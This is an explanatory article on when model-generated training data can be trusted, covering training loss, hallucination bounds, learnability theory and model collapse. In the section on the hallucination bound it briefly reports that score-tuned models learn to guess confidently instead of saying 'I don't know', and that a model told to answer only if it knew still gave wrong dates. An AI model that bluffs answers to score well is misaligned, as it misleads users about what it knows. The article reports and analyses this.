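# When model-generated text can be trusted as training data: learnability, sufficiency and fact-checking

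## What is synthetic training data, and why is fluent text not enough?

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train a language model. The model that writes the text is the generator, and the model that learns from it is the student, which may be a later version of the generator. Many projects also use a verifier, which accepts or rejects what the generator wrote. The verifier can be a person, a program, another model or a reference source. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a survey of earlier work, attributes the practice to a shortage of usable human data, privacy rules and the cost of paying people to annotate.

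Current generators write clear, well-organised prose on almost any subject, but because of how training works, that is weak evidence that a student model will learn anything true from it.

### What the training loss measures

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that does come next in the training text. The penalty, or loss, for a text of T tokens is

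L = −[ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}) ]

and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make L smaller. A low loss means that the model gave high probability to the text as it stands.

Suppose that a bridge in a small town opened in 1931, and take two sentences about it:

- "The Marlow Street bridge opened to traffic in 1931."
- "The Marlow Street bridge opened to traffic in 1937."

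The two sentences are identical up to the year, which we count as one token, so their losses can differ only there. A model trained on no text about the bridge might give each year of that decade a probability of about 0.02. The loss at the year is then −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, for both sentences, so the false one scores as well as the true one.

The update that follows doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true either. For each candidate token k, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for k is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the token printed in the text and 0 for all the others. The expression has no term for the facts about the bridge. If the text has 1937, training raises the score for 1937 by the same rule it would have applied to 1931. Suppose the student reads the false sentence often enough to give 1937 a probability of 0.9, while the probability of 1931 falls to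 0.001. The loss is now about 0.1 on the false sentence and about 6.9 on the true one. Measured by its loss on the training text, the student has improved by learning the wrong date.

Models get many dates right because the correct dates recur in their training data. The lay guide *Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that breaks off before the year. A model that completes it with "1776" has surfaced a fact from its training data. People have written 1776 after such words many times and other years rarely, so the most likely year is also the correct one. The accuracy came from the writers, who had some contact with the event or with records of it. Writers also make mistakes, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) assumes that a training corpus contains errors and half-truths. When the context is not enough to surface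 a fact, the model still produces a fluent next word, which may be false. The 2025 paper divides all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and one of its test prompts asks for a particular researcher's birthday, a question to which hundreds of answers look equally plausible.

Accuracy can also be lost when a model generates text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that predicting text and producing it have different aims, even though the same model can do both. A good predictor that lacks the bridge's date should spread its probability over many years. A generator that samples from that distribution has to print a single year, and if the right year has a probability of 0.02, it will print a wrong one 98 times in 100. The page then gives the date as 1937 without qualification, so a student trained on it can't learn how unsure the generator was.

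Readable prose may not be necessary for training. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) optimised training inputs directly in a model's internal number space, choosing them for the parameter updates they induce. When a sample is converted back into words, it is a jumble of word fragments and mixed scripts. Some of the jumble comes from the conversion, which loses information, and the inputs are not ordinary text. Still, the result shows that an input can be useful to a model without being readable.

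### What developers generate, and how much

Developers use generators in roughly four ways, which differ a good deal in how much the generator must supply from its own parameters.

Rephrasing starts from a real page. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a generator rewrite crawled web pages as either clean, Wikipedia-style prose or questions and answers. The facts should come from the page, though the generator can still garble them. For new documents, the same team gave the generator little more than keywords or an outline and asked for textbook chapters, so most of the facts had to come from the generator. Some projects fall between these two methods. The SYNTH corpus, which *It's All Training* (2026) describes, expands 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of new exercises. *Clinical Communication Processing with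 Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) surveys medical work in which a record or symptom list determines the facts and the generator turns them into, for example, a nurse's handover.

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models and found that, with larger data budgets, a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up, and textbook chapters alone led to a notably higher loss. Their main measure was the loss defined above, calculated on human text that the student had not seen. This is a sensible measure of prediction, but a student that had learned the wrong year for the bridge would have a slightly higher loss on one token and no increase elsewhere.

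Worked solutions are a third use. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a generator read a scientific passage, wrote a hard question inspired by it, and then answered the question without seeing the passage, to draw out as much reasoning as possible. This produced 4.3 million examples, about 31.7 billion tokens, but nobody can trace an answer back to the passage. For a set of factual questions used in the later *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took the opposite approach, extracting statements from Wikipedia articles and having a generator write each question from the statement and its context.

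Finally, a model can train on its own output. Liu and colleagues describe STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes out its reasoning on a problem. The developers discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer and train the model on the rest. Reinforcement learning works similarly, using a score for each attempt to guide the next update. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records over 100 million such attempts in four weeks.

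Published recipes for open models show how common synthetic data has become, although they more often give amounts than shares. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the model, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix, and the amount of generated text it read may differ from the amount DatologyAI produced. Nemotron 3 Nano trained on 25 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA produced 2.1 trillion new tokens by rephrasing web pages of the second-highest quality grade. Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on 20 trillion tokens. Web data made up about 49% of its first phase and 38% of its second, but that category includes both real and generated pages, so neither figure is a synthetic share.

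The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the models' developers found they were repeating their best data too often, so they used "targeted synthetic rephrasing at scale" to get more use out of it. Beam's first training stage looks more traditional, because Reflection AI's account of its 23.8 trillion tokens mostly covers crawled pages, source code and scanned PDFs.

Developers also reuse each other's generated text. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) came from NVIDIA's published Nemotron collection, which is partly synthetic. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also draws most of its web data from Nemotron. It repeats the synthetic portions for several passes and leaves out the large pools of medium-quality pages, so generated text weighs more in training than a count of unique tokens would suggest.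 Both projects used a release in which one mid-sized generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did all the rephrasing. If that generator makes a recurring error, models at three organisations have probably been trained on it.

### Evidence, safety and the three conditions

Text is *evidence* for a student if training on it makes the student's picture of the world more accurate. For example, after training on the text about the bridge, the student should assign a higher probability to 1931. A falling loss does not establish this, as the false sentence showed. Text is *safe* if training on it does not make the student less truthful, narrower or worse behaved. Text can be evidence without being safe. A million correct solutions to easy equations carry information about easy equations, but a student trained on little else may get worse at everything harder.

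*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) explains that a text generator is itself an estimate from finite data, so its output can carry its errors into the next round of training, which may spread or enlarge them. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reports that, in practice, loops in which a model mostly recycles its own text tend to fail through model collapse, a loss of quality or variety over repeated rounds. It reports much better results for loops with a persistent external signal, meaning information about the task from outside the generator, especially when a strict program such as a proof checker supplies it.

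We therefore need to ask what connects a body of generated text to the task, besides the generator's fluency. We divide this question into three conditions: learnability, sufficiency and truth. Each has its own literature, and the grouping is ours.

*Learnability* means that the generator could have acquired the knowledge or skill from the text available to it, and that the student can then acquire it from what the generator writes. For example, a generator with a calculator could multiply two very large primes and pose the product as a factoring question, with the two primes as the answer. It can do this for numbers of every size the task involves, and one multiplication confirms each answer, so the text is true and its coverage is complete. But nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. The generator worked backwards from the answer without being able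 to factor the product, and there is no good reason to expect a student to learn how from the examples. The student would most likely learn the format and answer new questions confidently with wrong factors.

*Sufficiency* means that the generator knows enough, and its text covers enough, for the real task. Generated code can be correct and easy to learn from but still insufficient. Developers often keep only the programs that pass unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's output and may themselves be written by a model. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that relying strictly on such tests tilts the training set towards simpler problems, which may then lack the harder parts of the real task. Some of the discarded programs were good, since 49% of the samples that failed the model-written tests passed tests written by junior programmers.

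The training loss does not show whether the generated data is missing some of the real cases. According to *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), training on data that covers only some of the real cases leaves the student's behavior on the rest unconstrained. A student that handles the missing cases perfectly can have the same loss on the generated set as one that gets them as wrong as possible.

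*Truth* is the condition that the claims in the text are correct, and truth-checking tests them against something other than the generator's fluency or confidence. A generator could write a history of the whole county around Marlow Street, covering every bridge, school and mill, and retell each entry in ten styles so that a student will remember it. That history would be learnable and leave nothing out, but if the generator filled gaps in its knowledge with plausible years, the student would see a made-up date such as 1937 ten times. Liu and colleagues report from practice that generated answers can teach a student to hallucinate, either because the answers are made up or because they train the student to answer questions to which it does not know the answer. The error rate depends on the generator. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) used automated tools to count generated documents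 with checkable factual errors, and found that the rate moved towards that of real text as the generator's own training data grew.

The check has to be independent of the generator because a critic with the same blind spots may approve its errors, as Apartsin and Aperstein warn. Fortunately, judging an example is usually easier than producing a good one. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) builds on that premise, and in its tests, training on generated examples matched training on clean data when a verifier that made no mistakes checked the examples. Verifiers that good are rare, as the paper also acknowledges, and most projects use weaker ones.

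The papers use some of these terms in other senses. Reflection AI calls data "unlearnable" when it is noise, such as hexadecimal dumps in a code archive, whereas learnability here concerns whether a skill can pass from generator to student. Kang and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of individual words in the test text that also occur in the training text, but here it means the share of real cases. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* applies "synthetic" to any training signal from an automated pipeline, and Liu and colleagues include simulations. "Checking" is the loosest term. When NVIDIA had a generator rewrite its Python files for Nemotron 3 Nano, it tested the results for syntax errors and ran a tool that grades code quality, but a program can pass both checks and still compute the wrong answer.

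## What can the generator itself have learned?

A generator learns grammar and facts from the same text, but it gets far more practice at grammar. Almost every English sentence shows how a verb agrees with its subject, so a model sees millions of examples of the rule and can apply it to new sentences. But someone's date of birth may appear only in one obituary, and reading a million other birthdays doesn't help the model work it out.

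Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call a fact *arbitrary* if its truth doesn't follow from anything else in the training text. Their example is a sentence about what one woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. *Systematic* facts follow rules. Perhaps nobody has ever written that 572 is less than 120,523, but a model that has learned the order of the numbers can correctly state it.

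A sentence about an arbitrary fact still has a systematic form. A model trained on thousands of obituaries learns that a name, the words "was born on", a day and a month go together, and it can fill in that form for anyone. Older models could not do this well. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, mostly produce gibberish. Kalai and Vempala say this is why hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, was not a major problem with them.

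### A lower bound on hallucination

Kalai and Vempala proved that a model which predicts text well must state false arbitrary "facts" at some minimum rate, even if everything it read was true. The proof holds even in an easy setting, where the training documents are independent draws from an unchanging source and each contains at most one arbitrary fact. It assumes that such falsehoods far outnumber facts, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. It also assumes that, after training, every statement the model has not read is equally likely to be true, although it extends to less even cases.

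The remaining assumption is *calibration*, which means that the model's probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, the statements that a calibrated generator produces with a probability of one in a million appear, on average, in one in a million real documents.

The argument starts from how much the training text left out. Take one document out of a training set of n documents and look for its fact in the others. The search fails exactly when the fact appeared only once, so the share of documents with such a fact estimates the chance that the next document will bring something new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. A calibrated model has to spread about that much probability over statements it has not read, because that is how often new ones turn up. But it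 cannot tell which of the unread statements are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen exactly once / n) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extends the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It compares generation with a yes-or-no task, in which a model must say whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any generator can do this task: it answers yes if the probability it gives the statement is above a threshold, namely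 1 divided by the number of possible errors. In the simplest case, without questions,

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (yes-or-no error rate) − (valid statements / errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at that threshold, which is the gap between the share of real text above it and the share of the model's own output above it. Ordinary training keeps δ small. When δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the loss, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the model can do little better than chance at judging birthdays it has not read. Its yes-or-no error rate on them is close to one half, and its generation error rate is then close to 1.

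As an example, suppose that a corpus has 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million concern 4 million well-known people, with 20 mentions each, and the other 20 million concern people whose birthday appears once. The *singleton rate* is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%. (Counted by person it would be 20 million out of 24 million, or 83%, but the theorem counts statements.) For arbitrary facts like these, with singleton rate sr and N training examples, the 2025 bound is

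error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The two middle terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. This bound cannot be much higher, because the paper also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most just over 20%. The bound depends on the amount of data. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the bound falls below 8%.

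A model can memorise every birthday it has read, so its wrong answers need not concern the 20 million people whose birthday appeared once. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that memorises these birthdays and guesses everyone else's. Its errors fall on people missing from the training text, and the singletons indicate only how often such people will come up.

The theorem assumes that questions mention each person as often as the training text does, but requests for synthetic data may not. A developer who asks a generator for a page on every name in an old parish register will ask about people missing from its training text far more often than the theorem assumes, and the error rate could be well above 20%. Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. If a biography contains ten arbitrary facts and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 89% of such biographies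 will contain at least one falsehood.

### What the bound leaves out

A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives both examples and concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained just to predict text.

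Developers usually train a base model further to turn it into an assistant. This can teach the model to decline a question, but declining does not supply the missing date, and the usual tests discourage declining. Of ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. When a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know", a model tuned for high scores learns to guess. A filter on synthetic data can have the same effect. If a developer keeps only the biographies that look complete, the ones in which the generator wrote that a detail was unknown are discarded.

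The statistical argument no longer applies when a generator works from a source document, because a checker can compare the output with the source and remove whatever the source does not support. Kalai and Vempala note that models still add unsupported claims, even when told to keep to the source, but find no clear statistical reason why they must. Rephrasing a real page is therefore more reliable than writing a textbook chapter from a few keywords. Web search is less dependable than a supplied document, since a model may find nothing useful and then guess.

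The bound also doesn't explain falsehoods about facts that recur in the training text. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, yet in 2023 models were notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, since the parameters also have to store many other kinds of information. Models can also fail at tasks that follow a simple rule, such as counting letters. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the right answer by spelling the word out first. The 2025 paper assumes that the two had similar training data and attributes the difference to the models. If so, V3 was trained on text from which a model could learn to count letters, but it did not learn to do so reliably.

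*Innovation* (2026) explains that the original proof defines a "fact" as a statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Errors in Wikipedia also count as facts, so a generator that repeats them may exceed the bound for reasons unrelated to rare facts.

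### Valid output without knowing the language

The problems so far have come from facts that have no pattern. A generator can also not know a pattern and still produce correct examples of it. Theorists study this with a game that goes back to Mark Gold in 1967. A *language* in this game is any set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a list L₁, L₂, L₃, … and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string of K eventually appears. The learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. It never sees an example of a string outside K, and nobody tells it whether its answers are right.

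In *identification*, the learner names a language after each new string and succeeds if from some step onwards it always names K. Gold showed that this is impossible even for simple families of languages, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families allow it. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task to *generation*, where the learner outputs a string at each step and succeeds if from some step onwards every output is new and belongs to K. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of languages, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

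An example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan with just two languages shows why generating from a language is easier than identifying it. One language contains all strings and the other only strings of even length. If the adversary has shown a thousand strings of even length, the learner still cannot tell which language it is in, because the next string may have odd length. But it can generate any new string of even length, because that string belongs to both languages.

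In that example, the learner can at least keep guessing the even-length language until an odd-length string appears, and it will eventually be right. With infinitely many languages, even this can fail. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a family of languages made up of integers. The language Lᵢ contains −i and every larger integer, so L₀ is 0, 1, 2, … and L₁ is −1, 0, 1, …. Another language, L∞, contains all the integers.

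A generator needs only one example from this family. Once it has seen 5, it can print 6, 7, 8 and so on, skipping any that have already appeared, because every language that contains 5 contains all larger integers. But no learner can identify every language in the family. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, … until the learner names L₀, which it must eventually do to succeed when K is L₀. Then the adversary shows −1 and continues counting upwards until the learner names L₁, then shows −2, and so on forever. Every integer eventually appears, so K is L∞, and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely many times.

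In both examples, the generator prints strings that belong to every language that could still be K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that there may be no new string common to all these languages. In one of their families, each language is an arithmetic progression mixed with an arbitrary finite set of stray numbers. At any point, the numbers seen so far could all be strays, so no other number is certain to be in K.

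At step t, their general algorithm therefore goes through the first t languages on the list in order. It keeps a language only if the language contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language that also contains them, so each kept language lies inside the one before. It then prints a new string from the last language it kept. After enough examples, K is always among the kept languages. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the languages kept after K are subsets of K, so it is safe to generate from them.

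The algorithm never identifies which of these languages is K, and it cannot detect when its mistakes have stopped. Charikar and Pabbaraju note that some orderings of the examples can delay that point arbitrarily long. They give a different algorithm for which the number of distinct examples needed depends on the language and the list, but not on the order of the examples. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a variant in which the adversary can feed the generator's own earlier output back to it, which breaks some of these guarantees but not others.

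### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm loses breadth as it becomes correct. Early on it prints strings outside K, and later it draws on smaller and smaller parts of K. The generator for the integer family has the same weakness because it only counts upwards, so if K is L∞ it never prints a new negative number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this loss.

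Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that for some families no generator can do this. In their version, the adversary may stop giving examples at any moment and leave the generator to continue alone. From some step onwards, whenever the adversary stops, the generator must make only finitely many mistakes and output every string in K that has not already appeared.

No generator succeeds on the integer family. The adversary again begins with 0, 1, 2, …. Since K may be L₀, a successful generator must reach a point at which it would print only finitely many negative numbers if it saw no more examples. The adversary then shows −1 and resumes counting upwards until the generator, given no more examples, would print only finitely many numbers below −1. The adversary then shows −2, and so on. K is therefore L∞, but at each of these infinitely many points the generator would have missed infinitely many negative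 integers if the examples had stopped.

A generator can sometimes cover a whole language if it is allowed a small amount of error. Charikar and Pabbaraju also consider a family made up of the set of all integers and every set formed by removing one integer from it. No learner can reliably identify which language in this family its examples come from. Yet a generator that ignores its examples and prints 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … covers every language in the family and makes at most one mistake.

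Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, replaced the adversary with random samples from K. They required the set of strings the generator can produce to come to match the unseen part of K as the number of samples grows. They found this impossible for most collections of languages, including every collection that no learner can identify. Their result applies only to generators for which one can decide whether the generator could ever print a given string, a large class that includes next-token predictors. Charikar and Pabbaraju's impossibility result applies to all generators, but only for particular collections of languages.

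The impossibility disappears if the learner also sees examples of strings outside K. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that it can then have both validity and breadth for every countable list. In the integer family, suppose that the learner has seen 0 and is told that −3 is not in K. Only L₀, L₁ and L₂ are left, and it can wait to see whether −1 or −2 turns up. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining could provide such negative examples for real models. A verifier that rejects false drafts also provides them, but the generator learns from them only if the developer uses the rejections in its training instead of just deleting the rejected drafts.

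Because of this trade-off, text meant to teach can have large gaps even if a sample of it contains no errors. In the earlier county history example, the generator filled its gaps with invented dates. It could instead leave out every bridge whose date it lacks. Someone who checks a hundred statements in that version will find no errors, and the check won't reveal the missing bridges. The text also gives the student no evidence about those bridges.

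### How far the results apply to real models

The hallucination bound assumes that the model is calibrated, and there is some evidence for that. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so. But picking one of four letters is much simpler than writing free text, and Kalai and Vempala concede that the calibration they assume, which concerns whole statements, may be infeasible to measure. The bound does not apply directly when the generator is a finished assistant, but it still indicates how often the underlying base model lacked the fact. In those cases, the assistant has to abstain, look the fact up or guess.

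Informal trials fit the theory but don't test it closely. In May 2025, Kalai and his co-authors tried their birthday prompt, which asks about Kalai himself, on DeepSeek-V3. Although told to answer only if it knew, the model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. None searched the web, and none gave the right title or year. These trials covered only a handful of questions, and developers have since replaced the models. The theory depends on how often the answers appeared in the training data, which nobody counted.

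The simplifying assumptions are wrong in ways that can raise or lower the rate of falsehoods. Errors in real training text raise it, and so do prompts unlike anything in that text. Real facts also overlap, which may lower it. For instance, an obituary that gives a person's age narrows the year of birth to two possibilities. Kalai and Vempala accept that such features of real text might bring the minimum rate below their bound. The 20% in the example is best read as a rough expectation for a base model on facts with no pattern.

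The results about generation in the limit are further from practice. They assume a learner with unlimited time and a list of candidate languages that includes the right one. Developers have neither, but they can tolerate an occasional false or missing sentence, which the strictest definitions forbid. The theorems rule out a general guarantee of full validity together with full breadth, but they don't show how much of a real subject a particular generator will leave out. To measure that, a developer needs a list, from a source other than the generator, of what the text should contain.

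## What happens when a model's own text returns to the training data?

Suppose a developer trains a student model on a generator's text, uses the student as the next generator, and repeats the process. This loop is *closed* if no new information about the task enters it after the first model. It is *open* if an external signal keeps entering, such as test results, source documents or new human writing. A short proof shows that a closed loop can lose the first model's information about the world but cannot add to it.

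### The data processing inequality

Let X be a fact about the world that the model should know, such as the year the Marlow Street bridge opened. Information theory measures uncertainty about X in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about X that learning Y removes. It is never negative, and is zero when Y is unrelated to X. I(X; Y | Z) is the average further reduction from learning Y when Z is already known.

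One round of a closed loop forms a chain:

X → Z₁ → D → Z₂

Here Z₁ is the current model, D is the text it generates, and Z₂ is the next model, trained on D. Each link in the chain depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it. The current model generates D from its parameters and random numbers, without new input from the world.

Together, Z₁ and D hold a certain amount of information about X. Counting it in either order gives the same total:

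I(X; Z₁) + I(X; D | Z₁) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z₁ | D)

The term I(X; D | Z₁) is zero, because someone who knows the whole model learns nothing more about the bridge from what the model happened to print. Therefore

I(X; D) = I(X; Z₁) − I(X; Z₁ | D) ≤ I(X; Z₁)

Applying the same argument to the next link gives I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; D), so the next model contains no more information about X than the current one. This is the *data processing inequality*, which *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies to models that generate their own training data. The inequality covers any such method that uses no outside signal about the target.

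A one-bit example shows the sizes involved. Suppose X is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the bridge opened before 1935, and both answers are equally likely at the start. A model whose belief is right 90% of the time holds

1 − [0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1)] ≈ 0.53 bits

about it. The model now writes one statement, which repeats its belief 90% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise. The statement is right if the belief is right and the model repeats it, or if the belief is wrong and the model happens to contradict it. The probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a statement that is right 82% of the time carries 0.32 bits.

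A student can recover some of the lost information by reading more statements. Three statements give about 0.47 bits about the bridge, and ten give about 0.53. After a thousand, the student can infer the model's belief almost with certainty, since about nine in ten statements agree with it. But the belief is wrong 10% of the time, and in those cases about nine in ten statements give the wrong answer, so more samples can't raise the student's information about the bridge above about 0.53 bits.

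### What an external signal adds

Hanyu Li, Zhengqi Sun and Xiaotie Deng, in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the inequality to open loops. If the developer trains the next model on D together with an external signal S, then

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information about X that S contains and D does not, so it is the most the signal can add. If the next model starts from the current one instead of from scratch, the same bound holds with Z₁ in place of D.

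In the one-bit example, let S be the answer of a verifier that is also right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the model's. The model's belief and the verifier's answer together hold 0.74 bits, compared with 0.53 for the belief alone. A second independent verifier would raise the total to 0.86. A copy of the model would add nothing, because its belief would be the same as the model's.

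A student that must always answer is still right only 90% of the time, even with the extra 0.21 bits, because the model and the verifier disagree in 18% of cases and each is then equally likely to be right. But when they agree, their shared answer is right 98.8% of the time. A developer who keeps only those answers gets much cleaner training text but discards the other 18% of cases. Real verifiers often share some of the generator's errors, which makes the gain smaller.

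In methods such as STaR and reinforcement learning, random sampling produces varied drafts, which the verifier checks. The random numbers are unrelated to X, so without the verifier they add no information about it.

Li, Sun and Deng stress that the signal must not drift along with the model, and they give an example from their own unfinished work. They trained a judge, a model that decides whether a response meets the user's requirements, such as being concise. They gave one version no written requirements, so it had to infer them from the conversation, and they trained it repeatedly on its own earlier output. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them in each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though its critiques looked plausible throughout.

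This is an informal observation, because they report neither acceptance rates nor the number of rounds. It also fits the theory only loosely. The inequality implies that the judge could not learn more about the users' real requirements from its own verdicts, but not that the judge would become stricter rather than more lenient. It also does not imply that the judge would get worse, since information about X may stay constant. Li, Sun and Deng describe collapse as the predicted outcome of a closed loop, but that prediction also relies on losses from finite samples and imperfect training.

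### How a model loses variety

The effect of finite samples is easiest to see with a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which has only two parameters, its mean and its variance (spread). We draw n samples from a Gaussian and fit a new Gaussian to them. Then we discard those samples, draw n more from the new Gaussian and repeat.

The standard fit sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimate comes out slightly low. Its expected value is the old variance multiplied by 1 − 1/n, and after k rounds

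expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With 100 samples per round and 100 rounds, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, which leaves about 37% of the original variance.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Factors of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, average 1, but applying both leaves 75% of the variance. The variance shrinks in most runs, but in a few it grows for a while, which keeps the average up. With 100 samples per round and the corrected formula, the median run has about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds.

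For language, the same team studied a model that stores only the frequency of each word. A word missing from one round's sample gets a frequency of zero and can never return. A word that occurred once in the original corpus has about a 63% chance of surviving one round. By their formula, its chance of surviving ten rounds is at least 16%, while a word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive that long. Repeated training is therefore most likely to lose facts that appear only once in the original text.

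These losses can be slow, because the number of rounds before a Gaussian loses most of its spread grows roughly in proportion to n, and developers train on very large samples. But the Gaussian example has only sampling error, and real models also lose information in other ways. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error from earlier work: a finite sample, a model that can't represent the true distribution, and a training procedure that doesn't find the best fit.

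### Replacing data and accumulating it

Model collapse became widely known through a 2023 preprint and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the preprint's experiment with OPT-125M, a small language model. Shumailov's team trained the model further on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose at first, then fell and levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first version's. Later versions also wrote text that the original model would never have produced.

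Many early studies, including this one, trained each new model on its predecessor's output and discarded the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In each round they sampled a dataset the same size as the original from the latest model, either replaced the earlier data with it or added it to that data, and trained a fresh model on the result. The loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

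GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests what happens when small models imitate the output of larger ones. The result varied with the type of data. A model that generated molecular structures behaved much like the language models. A model that generated images of faces still got worse when the data accumulated, though much more slowly, and it stopped producing finer details such as glasses.

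Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each fitted model generates new noisy data for the next. If every round replaces the data, the noise from all the rounds adds up, and after n rounds the expected test error is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, round i contributes only 1/i of the training set at the time. Its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

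1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulation also makes the training set larger, which could explain part of the benefit. To check this, the team replaced all the old data in each round but generated enough new data to match the accumulated total. The language models still got worse, though more slowly. With the same setup in the regression, round i adds an error proportional to 1/i, so the total error keeps growing.

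| Test error, as a multiple of the first model's | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data, same size each round | 10 | 100 |
| Replace the data, larger set each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep the original data and add to it | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The original proofs of the regression result concern the average error over many runs. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result by showing that, with probability one, the error in a single run grows without limit under replacement but not under accumulation.

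Accumulation prevents collapse because the original data stay in the training set, so no information about the world is lost. By the data processing inequality, the synthetic data add none. In the regression, every later model has a larger expected error than one trained on the original data alone. The language models' lower loss is compatible with this, because their later versions trained for more steps and the first may not have learned everything it could from the original stories.

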